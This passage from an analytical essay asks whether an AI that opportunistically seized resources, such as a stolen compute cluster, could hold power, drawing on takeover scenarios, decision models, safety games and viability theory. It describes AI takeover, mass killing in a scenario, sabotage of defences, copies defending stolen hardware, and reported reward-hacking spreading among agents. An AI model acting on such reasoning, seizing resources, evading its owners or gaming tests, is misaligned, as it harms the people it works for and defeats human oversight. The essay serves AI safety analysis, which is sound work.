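Both arguments therefore assume that power has already been secured. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Such an institution would not have seized power. In its account of AGI-based institutions, *Persistent Path-Dependence* also first assumes a global hegemon, which then trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and stores copies of it in several places. It adds that a single country could do the same within its own borders and later become dominant, or keep its share of power. This assumes less, but a country already has territory and an army, while the agent on the cluster has only enough electricity for a month.

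The holders in these arguments can also plan. An AGI that can do every task at least as well as any particular human can also predict an enemy's next move that well. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, but they don't argue that foresight could be one of those areas. Their third assumption gives the institution a drive to stay in power, which an agent that stole chips to finish a late job may lack. They show that a competent holder with a large lead could make its power easy to keep. An opportunistic AI would have to survive long enough to get such a lead, while its opponents were still strong.

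Defenders of this reply can point out that an AI that seized power would not have to plan everything at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades and use those decades to prepare for a few centuries. A much smaller holder of power could perhaps do the same over weeks, using each week to improve its defences. But it would need to recognise that its security was temporary. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and prominent people urged it to use that advantage to prevent anyone else from building them. For various reasons it did not, and the monopoly ended. An AI with a short planning horizon could lose its lead simply because it did not foresee that the lead would end.

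### One act with no reply

The defenders' best answer is that an AI may not need to hold dominance for any length of time, because a single act could leave nobody able to respond. Destruction, unlike control, lasts without anyone maintaining it. Suppose the agent on the cluster needs disk space and deletes the company's only copy of ten years of medical research. The owners cut the power an hour later and get their chips back, but they never recover the research.

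A large enough loss would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, even if the AI failed soon afterwards. So the critics can't conclude from an AI's short-sightedness that humanity would recover. But the act would have to be enormous. If it left a few capable governments with working computers, they could respond, and the AI would again face the contest the critics describe.

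*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes an act on this scale. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends months building factories and then, in mid-2030, kills most of humanity within hours in a biological attack and uses drones to kill the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the AI would be unlikely to win so easily. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also has cancer cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

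Against disease, Buterin proposes cleaner indoor air, constant testing that catches unknown infections early, and better ways to boost immunity. He estimates that together these could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. He also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. None of this would guarantee a human victory, and he calls his arguments speculative. They hold only if local authorities run physical security and aren't all controlled by the leading AI, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

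Buterin adds that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose. Like the losses from war that Barnett describes, this risk would deter only an AI that weighed it before acting. If an AI acted without weighing it, good defences would still leave more people able to fight back afterwards.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack and that slower AI progress would leave more time for it, but he doubted that anyone would be in a position to prepare. He expected that by the time of the attack, the leading AIs would have won the trust of their company and the government, and perhaps absorbed or bankrupted rival developers. He thought a rival six months behind would probably lose. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would have to build the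 defences too, and that if the best of them had formed a coalition against humans, they could fail to build whatever would stop the takeover, or build it badly.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He thought a six-month lag would be tolerable when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. To check for sabotage, he suggested asking the AI for its fifty best ideas for defence, asking human experts separately, and looking for good ideas that the AI left out. He conceded that a company probably wouldn't do this. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a show of funding many useful defences while neglecting the few that mattered, and that suspicious employees would struggle to persuade anyone that the neglect was deliberate.

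These replies may answer Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*, but they give little support to the idea of an opportunistic takeover. The AI Kokotajlo describes wins because it has spent years gaining trust, holding back rivals and working out which defences to sabotage, so it already has the foresight that the critics demand. An AI that struck because a chance appeared would have done none of this. It might still succeed if the chance was good enough and the defences were poor, and many of the defences Buterin describes were still under development when he wrote. But Kokotajlo said he could imagine "a messy war" instead of one decisive strike even for his patient AI. An unprepared AI is more likely to end up in such a war, with some of its opponents still armed and all of them aware of it.

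## The reply that many copies can defend what was seized

If a seizure leaves capable opponents in place, the long contest that the critics describe begins. Defenders of the idea of opportunistic takeover also reply that the AI could then win by numbers. An AI that controls enough chips can run many copies of itself, and the copies might guard what one of them seized even if none of them could see far ahead.

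### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains it already has the hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

To count them, he adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing such an AI would need. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that one copy, once trained, needs $10^{14}$ per second. The operations spent on training could therefore run a single copy for

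$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

which is about 300 million years. The same computing power could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a population equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age people. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware for more.

This estimate reflects the time when it was made, and it changes in proportion to either assumption. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy was ten times higher, which by itself would cut the population to about 30 million. (Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger number than his.) In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI already had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

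Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pictures fewer but faster workers than Karnofsky does. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay of his, in which a developer could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He matched the number of instances to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Three million copies at a hundred times human speed would do 300 million years of human work in a year, the same total as Karnofsky's. The speed itself would also help with defence, because a copy that fast could fit four days of thinking into the first hour after an attack, although Amodei adds that the physical world might not respond any faster.

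The agent on the cluster could run far fewer copies than this. If each copy needs eight chips, ten thousand chips will run 1,250 copies, and every copy guarding the cluster leaves fewer chips for the late job. To run millions of copies, the agent would have to seize a leading developer's hardware or hold the cluster long enough to grow.

Karnofsky accepts that humans could switch off the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs. He still expects a large population of them to find some way to make itself safe from shutdown, and then to gather enough resources to overpower humanity. This is a general judgment about what so many capable minds could do, and it doesn't depend on any one method. But he also assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another and plan about as well as people do. He compares them to revolutionaries who avoid doomed attacks until they have a real chance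 of winning. His copies therefore have the foresight that critics say is needed to keep power, and the argument needs further support before it applies to an AI that lacks it.

### What numbers can replace

An agent with copies in several buildings could keep running when one building loses power. The copies could keep constant watch over the logs and payments, and repair damage quickly, for example by rewriting software minutes after someone breaks it. They could also divide a long plan into pieces short enough for each copy to manage.

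Redundancy, monitoring and repair can all run as standing routines, and each reduces how much the agent has to predict. A second site protects it against a fire, a power cut or a raid on the first, even if it doesn't know which is coming. Monitoring reveals threats earlier, and quick repair lets the agent recover from some threats it notices late.

In the critics' case, accidents made up 2 points of the agent's 5% weekly loss rate. As a rough estimate, if spare copies and quick repairs prevented every accident but none of the attacks, the weekly rate would fall to 3% and the agent's chance of lasting a year would rise from 7% to 21%. But however many copies the agent ran, those watching the cluster would not see the security firm tracing payments in its own offices, and those writing code could not make spare chips arrive in less than six months.

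Copies can divide the work of a plan among themselves, but the group still needs the foresight to decide what that work should be. For example, one copy might need only an hour to order chips from a second supplier. But for the group to plan that order in January, some copy has to realise by then that the first supplier may stop delivering in June.

### Whether short horizons add up

Human organisations give some reason to think that a group can plan further ahead than most of its members do. A shipyard can spend six years building a ship even though most of its workers think no further than this week's job. But it also employs a few people to plan years ahead, so the example doesn't show whether the other workers could build the ship without them.

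*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) offers the most useful argument for this reply. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-hour AGI could take exams and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, while a one-month AGI could found a startup or supervise a large project. His scale more or less ends at a year, because he thinks people can almost always break longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into subtasks that don't require the full context. He also proposes a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*.

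Ngo doesn't go so far as to say that if a ten-year project splits into one-year pieces, a one-year project might split into one-week pieces. He says the full context often helps people even when they could do without it, and he considers coherence over time a very difficult problem. A commenter under his post described spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. By the end, the commenter had a set of connected concepts specific to that device and could immediately list what a weaker laser would change. A series of people who each spent an hour on the sensor might never have built up that understanding, however good their notes.

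How long an agent works also differs from how far ahead it can plan. An analyst can spend an hour forecasting next year's chip supply. If the agent's copies could do this, they could pass the forecast along in notes, and it would hardly matter that each worked only briefly. But the critics have in mind an AI that cannot foresee anything more than, say, three days ahead, however long it works, and every copy of it has the same limit.

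Such copies could still try to chain their predictions. One copy predicts what the owners might do by Wednesday, others start from each of those possibilities and predict as far as Saturday, and ten of these three-day links reach a month ahead. If the owners have five plausible moves at each link, there are $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, sequences to consider. The 1,250 copies on the cluster could give each sequence its own copy for only four links, or twelve days, while a population like Karnofsky's could cover all ten. The copies together might then have foresight that no single copy has, but only if they think of the right moves. If each list of five moves has a 90% chance of including what the owners actually do, the chance that the ten-link sequences include what actually happens is only about 35%.

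Experiments on dividing up work have had mixed results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate AI agent and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance of getting $s$ moves right with a required lead of $k$ votes is

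$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With $p$ at 99.9% and a required lead of three votes, the system has about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake. A single agent with the same error rate would almost certainly make one within the first ten thousand moves. The system did solve the puzzle without a mistake, using a small, cheap model.

However, the prompt told every agent the overall strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Their result is good evidence that short-lived copies could reliably follow a very long plan, but it provides little evidence about whether they could devise one. The puzzle also had no opponent trying to undo the agents' moves.

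People struggled to work in short turns when nobody had given them a plan. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 volunteers took turns working on programming problems for ten minutes each. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started forty problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived until the last of 41 players because nobody had time to understand the code well enough to find it. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and thinly spread, and that they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. One participant remembered making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which suggests that the relay worked better when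 earlier players did some planning for later ones.

AI agents have since done much better on large projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because they kept waiting for one another. Cursor changed how they shared the file, which removed the waiting, but the agents then made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Cursor next separated planners, which studied the code and created tasks, from workers, which did the tasks, and had a judge decide after each cycle whether to continue. Under this system, the agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

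This is better evidence for the defenders than the puzzle is, because the planners kept deciding what to do next and didn't need a complete plan at the start. The agent on the cluster could renew its plans every week in the same way. But those planners had to see what the project needed, which they could do by reading its code. The owners would hide their preparations, so the agent's planners would have to predict work they couldn't inspect.

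### When every copy makes the same mistake

The opinions of a thousand copies of one system aren't independent. Voting only helps if each copy is more likely to be right than wrong. If most copies overlook that the bank might freeze the account, more votes make the group more likely to overlook it. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers to the same move were both wrong more often than would be expected by chance, and one move took eighteen rounds of voting. They reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. An agent could do the same, but it would still miss wrong answers that were confident and well formatted.

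Amodei raises a similar problem for humans who hope that good AI systems will keep bad ones in check. Developers use broadly similar training techniques, which may fail together, and the industry's systems may all derive from a few base models. Similarity would also hurt an AI that relied on its copies. Suppose the agent runs at five sites, each with a 5% chance of being lost in any week, and rebuilds whatever it loses. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same week is about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose the owners also have a 1% chance each week of finding a trick that works on every copy. The chance of losing all five sites in a given week rises to about 1%, which leaves the agent a 59% chance of lasting the year, and adding a sixth site would hardly change that.

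### Who acts on a warning

Copies that notice a threat must also agree on which of them will deal with it. In human groups, people often leave a problem to others because nobody in particular is responsible for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of one manager and eight coders to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

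With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 36 and 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but only 5 and 1 with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator who knows how a model behaves alone, or even in one kind of team, can't assume that another team of the same model will behave the same way.

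On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more, especially when the manager also wrote a safety specification. A similar arrangement helped teams that wrote consulting proposals. All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' systems might behave differently.

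The copy that pays the cluster's electricity bill might notice an odd question from the power company and ignore it, assuming that security is another copy's job. The agent could put one copy in charge of defence to make sure that somebody acted on the warning, but that copy could plan no further ahead than the others.

### Habits that spread

A population of copies can also drift from what its members were supposed to do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and its instructions forbade cheating. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams whose members could read one another's work, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted by the system went on to cheat, compared with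 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

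The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but the effect almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. That gives some support to resetting copies to prevent drift, even though resetting loses some of their knowledge. Cursor's developers also found that their agents needed periodic fresh starts.

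Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Vaid tested whether agents could defend seized resources against someone trying to take them back. If the same habits carried over to a stolen cluster, they could weaken its defence. A copy assigned to check the logs might mark them as checked without reading them, and its neighbours might learn to do the same. This seems a particular risk for an agent that stole the chips as a shortcut. The copies' readiness to imitate each other could also help the agent, because a good repair could spread as easily as a cheat. Whether repairs or cheats spread more would depend partly on how well the copies could tell a sound defence from one that only looked sound, which can be hard before an attack.

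### AIs that are not copies

Karnofsky's 2022 argument is strongest if AIs throughout the economy join the same side, including the ones humans are using for help. He assumed this coordination and thought it could happen in many ways. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, put more weight on the difficulty of coordinating. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover might lie in coordination between AIs, such as those at different companies. He still thought humans would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, especially if they were far more capable than people.

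Seizing power opportunistically is a poor way to build such a coalition. The agent can copy itself onto every chip in the cluster, but the AI systems at the bank and the security firm belong to other companies and have no stake in its overdue job. To win them over, the agent would have to find out what they wanted and offer it before their owners put them to work recovering the cluster.

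## When reacting is enough and when looking ahead is needed

An AI that could seize power has to weigh what it would gain against how long it could keep that power. Saklakov (2026) gives a simple model of this choice in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI earns a reward $r$ each period it is running. While humans are in charge, there is a probability $p$ each period that they shut it down permanently. The AI can instead take over, at a one-off cost $C$. A discount factor $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI values later rewards. If $g$ is 0.99, a reward is worth 1% less for each period the AI has to wait for it.

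Cooperating is worth

$$\frac{r}{1-g(1-p)}$$

because the AI has a $(1-p)^t$ chance of still running after $t$ periods. Taking over is worth

$$-C+\frac{gr}{1-g}$$

because the AI pays the cost, goes without one period's reward and then collects $r$ in every later period.

Suppose the agent faced this choice before it stole the cluster, with periods of a week, $g$ at 0.99 and a 1% chance each week that its owners would shut it down. Cooperating is worth about 50 weeks' reward and a takeover with no extra losses is worth 99, so the agent should accept extra losses of up to 48.75 weeks' reward to take over. For an AI that cares little about the future, with $g$ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown in every period, even a takeover with no extra losses isn't worthwhile, because the AI would give up a reward now for a future it mostly ignores.

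Saklakov calls an AI with a low $g$ short-sighted, but $g$ describes its goal horizon. Every AI in the model has an unlimited planning horizon and knows exactly what a takeover would bring. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI never loses control afterwards, which makes takeover very valuable. His broader argument that almost any misaligned AI will want to take over relies on the same assumptions, since he treats takeover as the only sure way to avoid shutdown.

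### Adding a loss rate

It is easy to drop the second assumption, though Saklakov doesn't do so. Let $q$ be the AI's loss rate after the takeover, and suppose that any loss is final. Taking over is then worth

$$-C+\frac{gr}{1-g(1-q)}$$

and the agent's willingness to pay falls quickly as $q$ rises:

| Weekly loss rate after takeover | Value of the power, in weeks' reward | Highest cost worth paying |
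|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 90.1 | 39.8 |
| 0.5% | 66.2 | 16.0 |
| 1% | 49.7 | below zero |
| 5% | 16.6 | below zero |

Even an effortless takeover benefits the agent only if the weekly loss rate is below about 0.98%, so taking power has to make the agent safer than it was when it obeyed its owners. At the 5% rate in the critics' example, the agent would give up 50 weeks' worth of reward and get less than 17 weeks' worth in return.

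An agent with poor foresight might not know its loss rate. Suppose a takeover means giving up 30 weeks' reward and the true rate is 0.5%. If the agent assumes that nobody will ever take the cluster back, it expects to gain almost 19 weeks' reward, but on average it loses 14. Saklakov argues that peace between humans and an AI can be stable only if the AI expects to lose by taking over. In the extended model, humans could meet that condition by being good at recovering power, but only if the AI knew they were.

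### Holding power indefinitely

Discounting makes these figures less demanding, because an agent that cares less about distant years can tolerate losing power in them. But discounting doesn't help answer whether control could last. At a constant loss rate of 1% a week, the agent has a 37% chance of still holding the cluster after 100 weeks and less than a 1% chance after 500. If the rate starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth of its value each week, the agent has about a 90% chance of holding the cluster forever.

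The difference comes from the sum of the rates. If $q_i$ is the chance of losing power in week $i$, given that the agent has held it until then, its chance of lasting $n$ weeks is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)\ \le\ e^{-(q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n)}$$

If the rates add up to infinity, the right-hand side falls to zero, so the agent is certain to lose eventually. If every rate is below 1 and they add up to a finite number, the agent has some chance of never losing. The shrinking rates in the example add up to 0.1, and $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.90.

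A weekly chance of loss that falls towards zero may not be enough for the agent to keep the cluster forever. If the chance is 1% in the first week, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum of the weekly chances grows without limit, so the agent will certainly lose the cluster one day. But it would still have about an 87% chance of holding it after a million weeks, or some 19,000 years. Someone worried about lock-in therefore doesn't need to show that the agent could hold the cluster forever. It matters more if the weekly chance stops falling at a level above zero, even a small one. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each week but stops falling at 0.01%, the agent has only about a 54% chance of holding the cluster for a century.

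An agent's loss rate could fall without the agent planning for it. If every failed attack uses up a tenth of what the owners have left to attack with, and the loss rate falls in proportion, an agent that only reacted would have the 90% chance of holding the cluster forever. If the owners instead learn enough from each failure to raise the rate by a tenth, the agent's chance of still holding the cluster drops below half after 22 weeks. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has a falling loss rate, because its opponents have little left to attack with and it watches what they learn.

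### A game with two sites

A small game shows what kind of defence could keep the loss rate at zero. Suppose the agent runs at two sites and loses if both are ever down at once. Each round, the owners can knock out one site, and then the agent takes one action, such as rebuilding a site.

An agent that follows the rule "rebuild what is down" keeps control forever. Each round, the owners knock out one site, the agent rebuilds it from the other, and the next round starts with both running. This defence is reactive and needs no memory of earlier rounds.

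Now suppose the owners can spend rounds preparing without the agent seeing, and two rounds of preparation let them strike both sites at once. An agent that follows the rule "Rebuild what is down" loses in the third round. It does nothing for the first two rounds because nothing is down, and then it has no site left to rebuild from.

The agent can still keep control with a slightly longer rule: rebuild if a site is down, otherwise inspect. This works if an inspection erases any preparation the owners have made. Whenever they use a round to prepare, both sites are running, so the agent inspects and the owners have to start again. The agent never has to guess whether they are preparing, but somebody must think of the rule before the third round, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

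The routine works only if the owners have to choose between attacking and preparing. If they can do both in one round, they can knock out a site each round to keep the agent busy with repairs while they prepare the double strike. The agent then loses by the third round whatever it does. If it skips a repair to inspect, the owners knock out its other site in the next round. Even perfect foresight would not prevent the loss. The agent needs a second action in each round so that it can both rebuild and inspect, and extra copies might provide that.

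Finally, suppose the owners prepare in a new way that the inspections don't recognise. The inspections have covered the software, but this time the owners bribe the repair crews. The agent finds nothing wrong in either round, and then both sites go down. To prevent this by planning, the agent would have to realise that someone might bribe the crews and add a check on them before the owners were ready. The owners could then look for something else that the inspections missed, so the agent would have to keep anticipating them, which is the sustained foresight that the critics say a holder needs.

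Overwhelming superiority could also save the agent. Suppose it has a third site and can rebuild one site per round, while the owners need two new rounds to prepare each double strike. "Rebuild what is down" then works again, even if the agent doesn't know how the owners hit two sites at once, because one site keeps running and the agent can restore the other two before the next double strike is ready. If the owners find a way to hit three sites at once, the agent needs a fourth. To be safe against every new method, it would need more sites than the owners could ever strike together, or a way to stop them from striking at all.

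Foresight wouldn't guarantee permanent control. If the owners invent a new method every three months and the agent anticipates each one with 99% reliability, the agent has about a 67% chance of still being in power after ten years and forty inventions. If the inventions never stop and its reliability never improves, it will eventually lose. The critics are right that a fixed routine fails against opponents who keep inventing, but a fixed level of foresight only delays failure.

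### Why a fixed rule can be enough

Computer scientists call a contest like this a safety game. One player tries to avoid certain bad positions forever, and the other tries to force the first into them. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the basic theorem that from every starting position, one of the two players has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does.

That strategy can be very simple. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that if a player can win a safety game at all, the player can win it with a memoryless strategy, a fixed rule for choosing each move based only on the current position. This is the best formal support for the defenders, because a holder with a good enough rule never needs to plan while playing such a game.

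Someone still has to look ahead to find the rule. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the standard method, which starts with the positions in which the holder has already lost and works backwards. It adds every position from which the challenger can move to one of those, and every position from which all of the holder's moves lead to one. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining positions are safe, and the holder's rule is to always move to a safe one.

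In the game where the owners can attack and prepare in the same round, this method reveals how bad the agent's situation is:

1. The agent is lost if the owners start a round with one site already down, or with two rounds of preparation behind them.
2. It is therefore lost if, on its own turn, one site is down and the owners have finished two rounds of preparation. It has one action and would need two.
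3. The owners can bring that about from any round that they start with one round of preparation behind them, so the agent is lost there too.
4. They can get to that point from the opening position, because after their first move the agent can either rebuild or inspect, and both choices lose.

The agent's defeat is therefore certain even before the first attack, when both sites are running and no preparation is under way. If it had planned before moving to the two sites, it could have foreseen this while it might still have arranged for a second action.

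Finding the rule soon becomes impractical as games get larger. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a method whose running time grows with the number of positions multiplied by the number of actions. That is quick for two sites. But if each of the cluster's ten thousand chips can be working or broken, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and that leaves out the bank account and the court cases. A simple rule that covered few positions would help, but *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) notes that even roughly approximating the smallest number of positions a rule must cover is NP-hard, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no efficient method works in every case. In practice, the agent would have to rely on rules that seemed good and had not yet failed.

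The theorem about fixed rules applies only if the player can see the current position, which the agent can't do when the owners prepare in secret. The inspection routine worked anyway only because it cleared away any preparation there might have been. A holder may also need some memory if what counts as losing depends on past events. For example, if the bank assigns the agent one of five code words and asks for it a month later, the agent has to remember the word. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) shows that the exact amount of memory needed is the largest number of histories such that, for any two of them, each permits some future that the other rules out. So a standing routine may have to include keeping good records.

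The theorem's most important condition is that all possible moves are known from the start. An owner who bribes a repair crew has made a move that wasn't in the game when the agent worked out its rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a rule will work if the opponent can add moves.

### Staying inside the limits

Real contests don't come with a list of positions, and many of the things a holder has to maintain, such as money and electricity, change gradually. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study how such systems can stay within their limits. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) contrasts it with optimal control theory, in which a decision maker compares whole paths into the future and so needs information about what is coming. A system that only has to stay viable can carry on as before while it is well inside its limits.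 When it reaches the edge, it has to find a course back inside or widen the limits, and it "dies" if it can do neither.

Aubin calls this policy opportunism. In *Viability Theory* (1991), he writes that the theory "does not require any knowledge of the future". This seems to imply that an AI that seized power opportunistically could keep it by ignoring the future until it was nearly in trouble and then reacting.

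But the policy only works if the limits are in the right place. As Aubin (1992) explains in *Static and Dynamic Issues in Economic Theory*, every point on the edge must have some available move that leads back inside. Suppose the agent needs 8,000 working chips, 100 burn out each month and new ones take six months to arrive. If it waits until 8,000 are left to order more, it will fall to 7,400 before the first delivery. If it starts ordering a steady supply at 8,600, it will always have enough. An agent with no foresight could follow the rule "order chips when 8,600 are left" for years, but someone has to look six months ahead to work out the figure.

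Viability theorists call the positions from which a system can stay within its limits forever the viability kernel. A system can be within its limits but outside the kernel. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, give the example of a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. The residents want to keep the phosphorus below a certain level, and there is a limit to how fast the farmers can cut their fertiliser use. From some starting points, the lake is still clean, but its phosphorus will exceed the limit even if the farmers make the largest cuts they are willing to. Similarly, an agent with 8,100 chips and none on order has enough for today's work but can no longer avoid running short.

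A short planning horizon makes such positions hard to recognise. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) approximates the kernel by finding all positions from which a system can survive for $k$ steps. This set always contains the true kernel but may also contain positions that are doomed later. In the game where the owners attack and prepare at the same time, an agent that looks two rounds ahead concludes that it is safe because it can survive both rounds. It would have to look three rounds ahead to see that it can't win.

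The same method shows why a holder may not need to look very far ahead. The set shrinks as $k$ grows, but if one more step removes nothing, no later step will either, and the set is exactly the kernel. How far ahead the holder must look depends on the slowest thing it has to prepare for. For the cluster's chip supply, a planner that looked far enough ahead to cover the delivery time might already have the right reorder level for every later year.

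A holder may not know how its opponents will behave or how fast its chips will fail. Alvarez and colleagues face similar uncertainty, because their farmers and officials disagree about how the lake works. They look for a smaller set of positions from which one can stay within the limits under every one of the conflicting models. A holder could likewise prepare for the slowest supplier and the most determined owners it could imagine. This would use some resources, and it would still be exposed to whatever it hadn't imagined. Aubin himself thought in 1991 that viability theory was not ready for practical application, so it is best treated here as a way to think about the problem and not as evidence that an AI would succeed.

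### Having enough ways to respond

The two-site game also shows that a holder can foresee an attack and still be unable to stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the cybernetics term "requisite variety" for the capacity a system needs to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals. This includes physical force, but also how often, how quickly and how far away the system can act, and whether its decisions use all the power it has. The paper uses the term to explain how humans can stay in control, but an AI would need the same capacity to hold what it had taken.

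The agent lacked variety when the owners could attack and prepare at once, because it could act only once per round. When they bribed the repair crews, it had enough actions but no check that covered the crews. Aubin writes that, in his models, a system can survive more disturbances when it has more workable responses at a given moment. For the agent, those disturbances could include attacks it hadn't predicted.

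Variety and foresight can therefore partly replace each other. The fewer options a holder has, the more accurately it has to predict attacks to use those options well. The agent on the cluster starts with one building, one bank account and no allies, so it would need foresight most in the first weeks, before it had a chance to acquire anything else.

### Long-term power as a side effect

An agent may hold power for a long time without ever having wanted to. In the two-site game, an agent that rebuilds only to survive the current round will hold both sites forever. In a LessWrong discussion of *training time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, two people considered whether something like this could happen in a real takeover. In the scenario they considered, machines seize data centres, fill them with images of good news forever, and stop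 or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

One person took this to be a deliberate bid for long-term power. The post's author weakly expected the machines to have shorter-term aims, such as protecting themselves for the moment, that would also give them long-term power. The first person agreed that seeking short-term power for short-term goals could lead to long-term power. Neither tried to show how likely this was.

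Saklakov's model suggests that such an AI might seize power for an immediate benefit. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 won't take over without one. With a 50% chance of shutdown in each period and no chance of losing power afterwards, a gain worth slightly more than a third of one period's reward would be enough. The agent on the cluster benefits immediately from its theft because the extra chips speed up a late job. If another urgent job arrives every week, the agent will have a new reason every week to keep the chips.

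The agent's short-term defences could also have lasting effects. If it destroys the security firm's computers to survive the day, the firm may still be without them months later. Enough acts like this could make the loss rate fall over time, even though the agent never planned that far ahead.

The side effect doesn't extend to defences that take a long time to become useful. According to the post, machines with short-term aims wouldn't set up a system that would lock in their power in ten years but give them none before then. For the same reason, an agent that cares only about this week wouldn't order chips that arrive in six months. It might beat every attack by the owners and still lose the cluster as its hardware wore out.

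## Whether humans could take the power back

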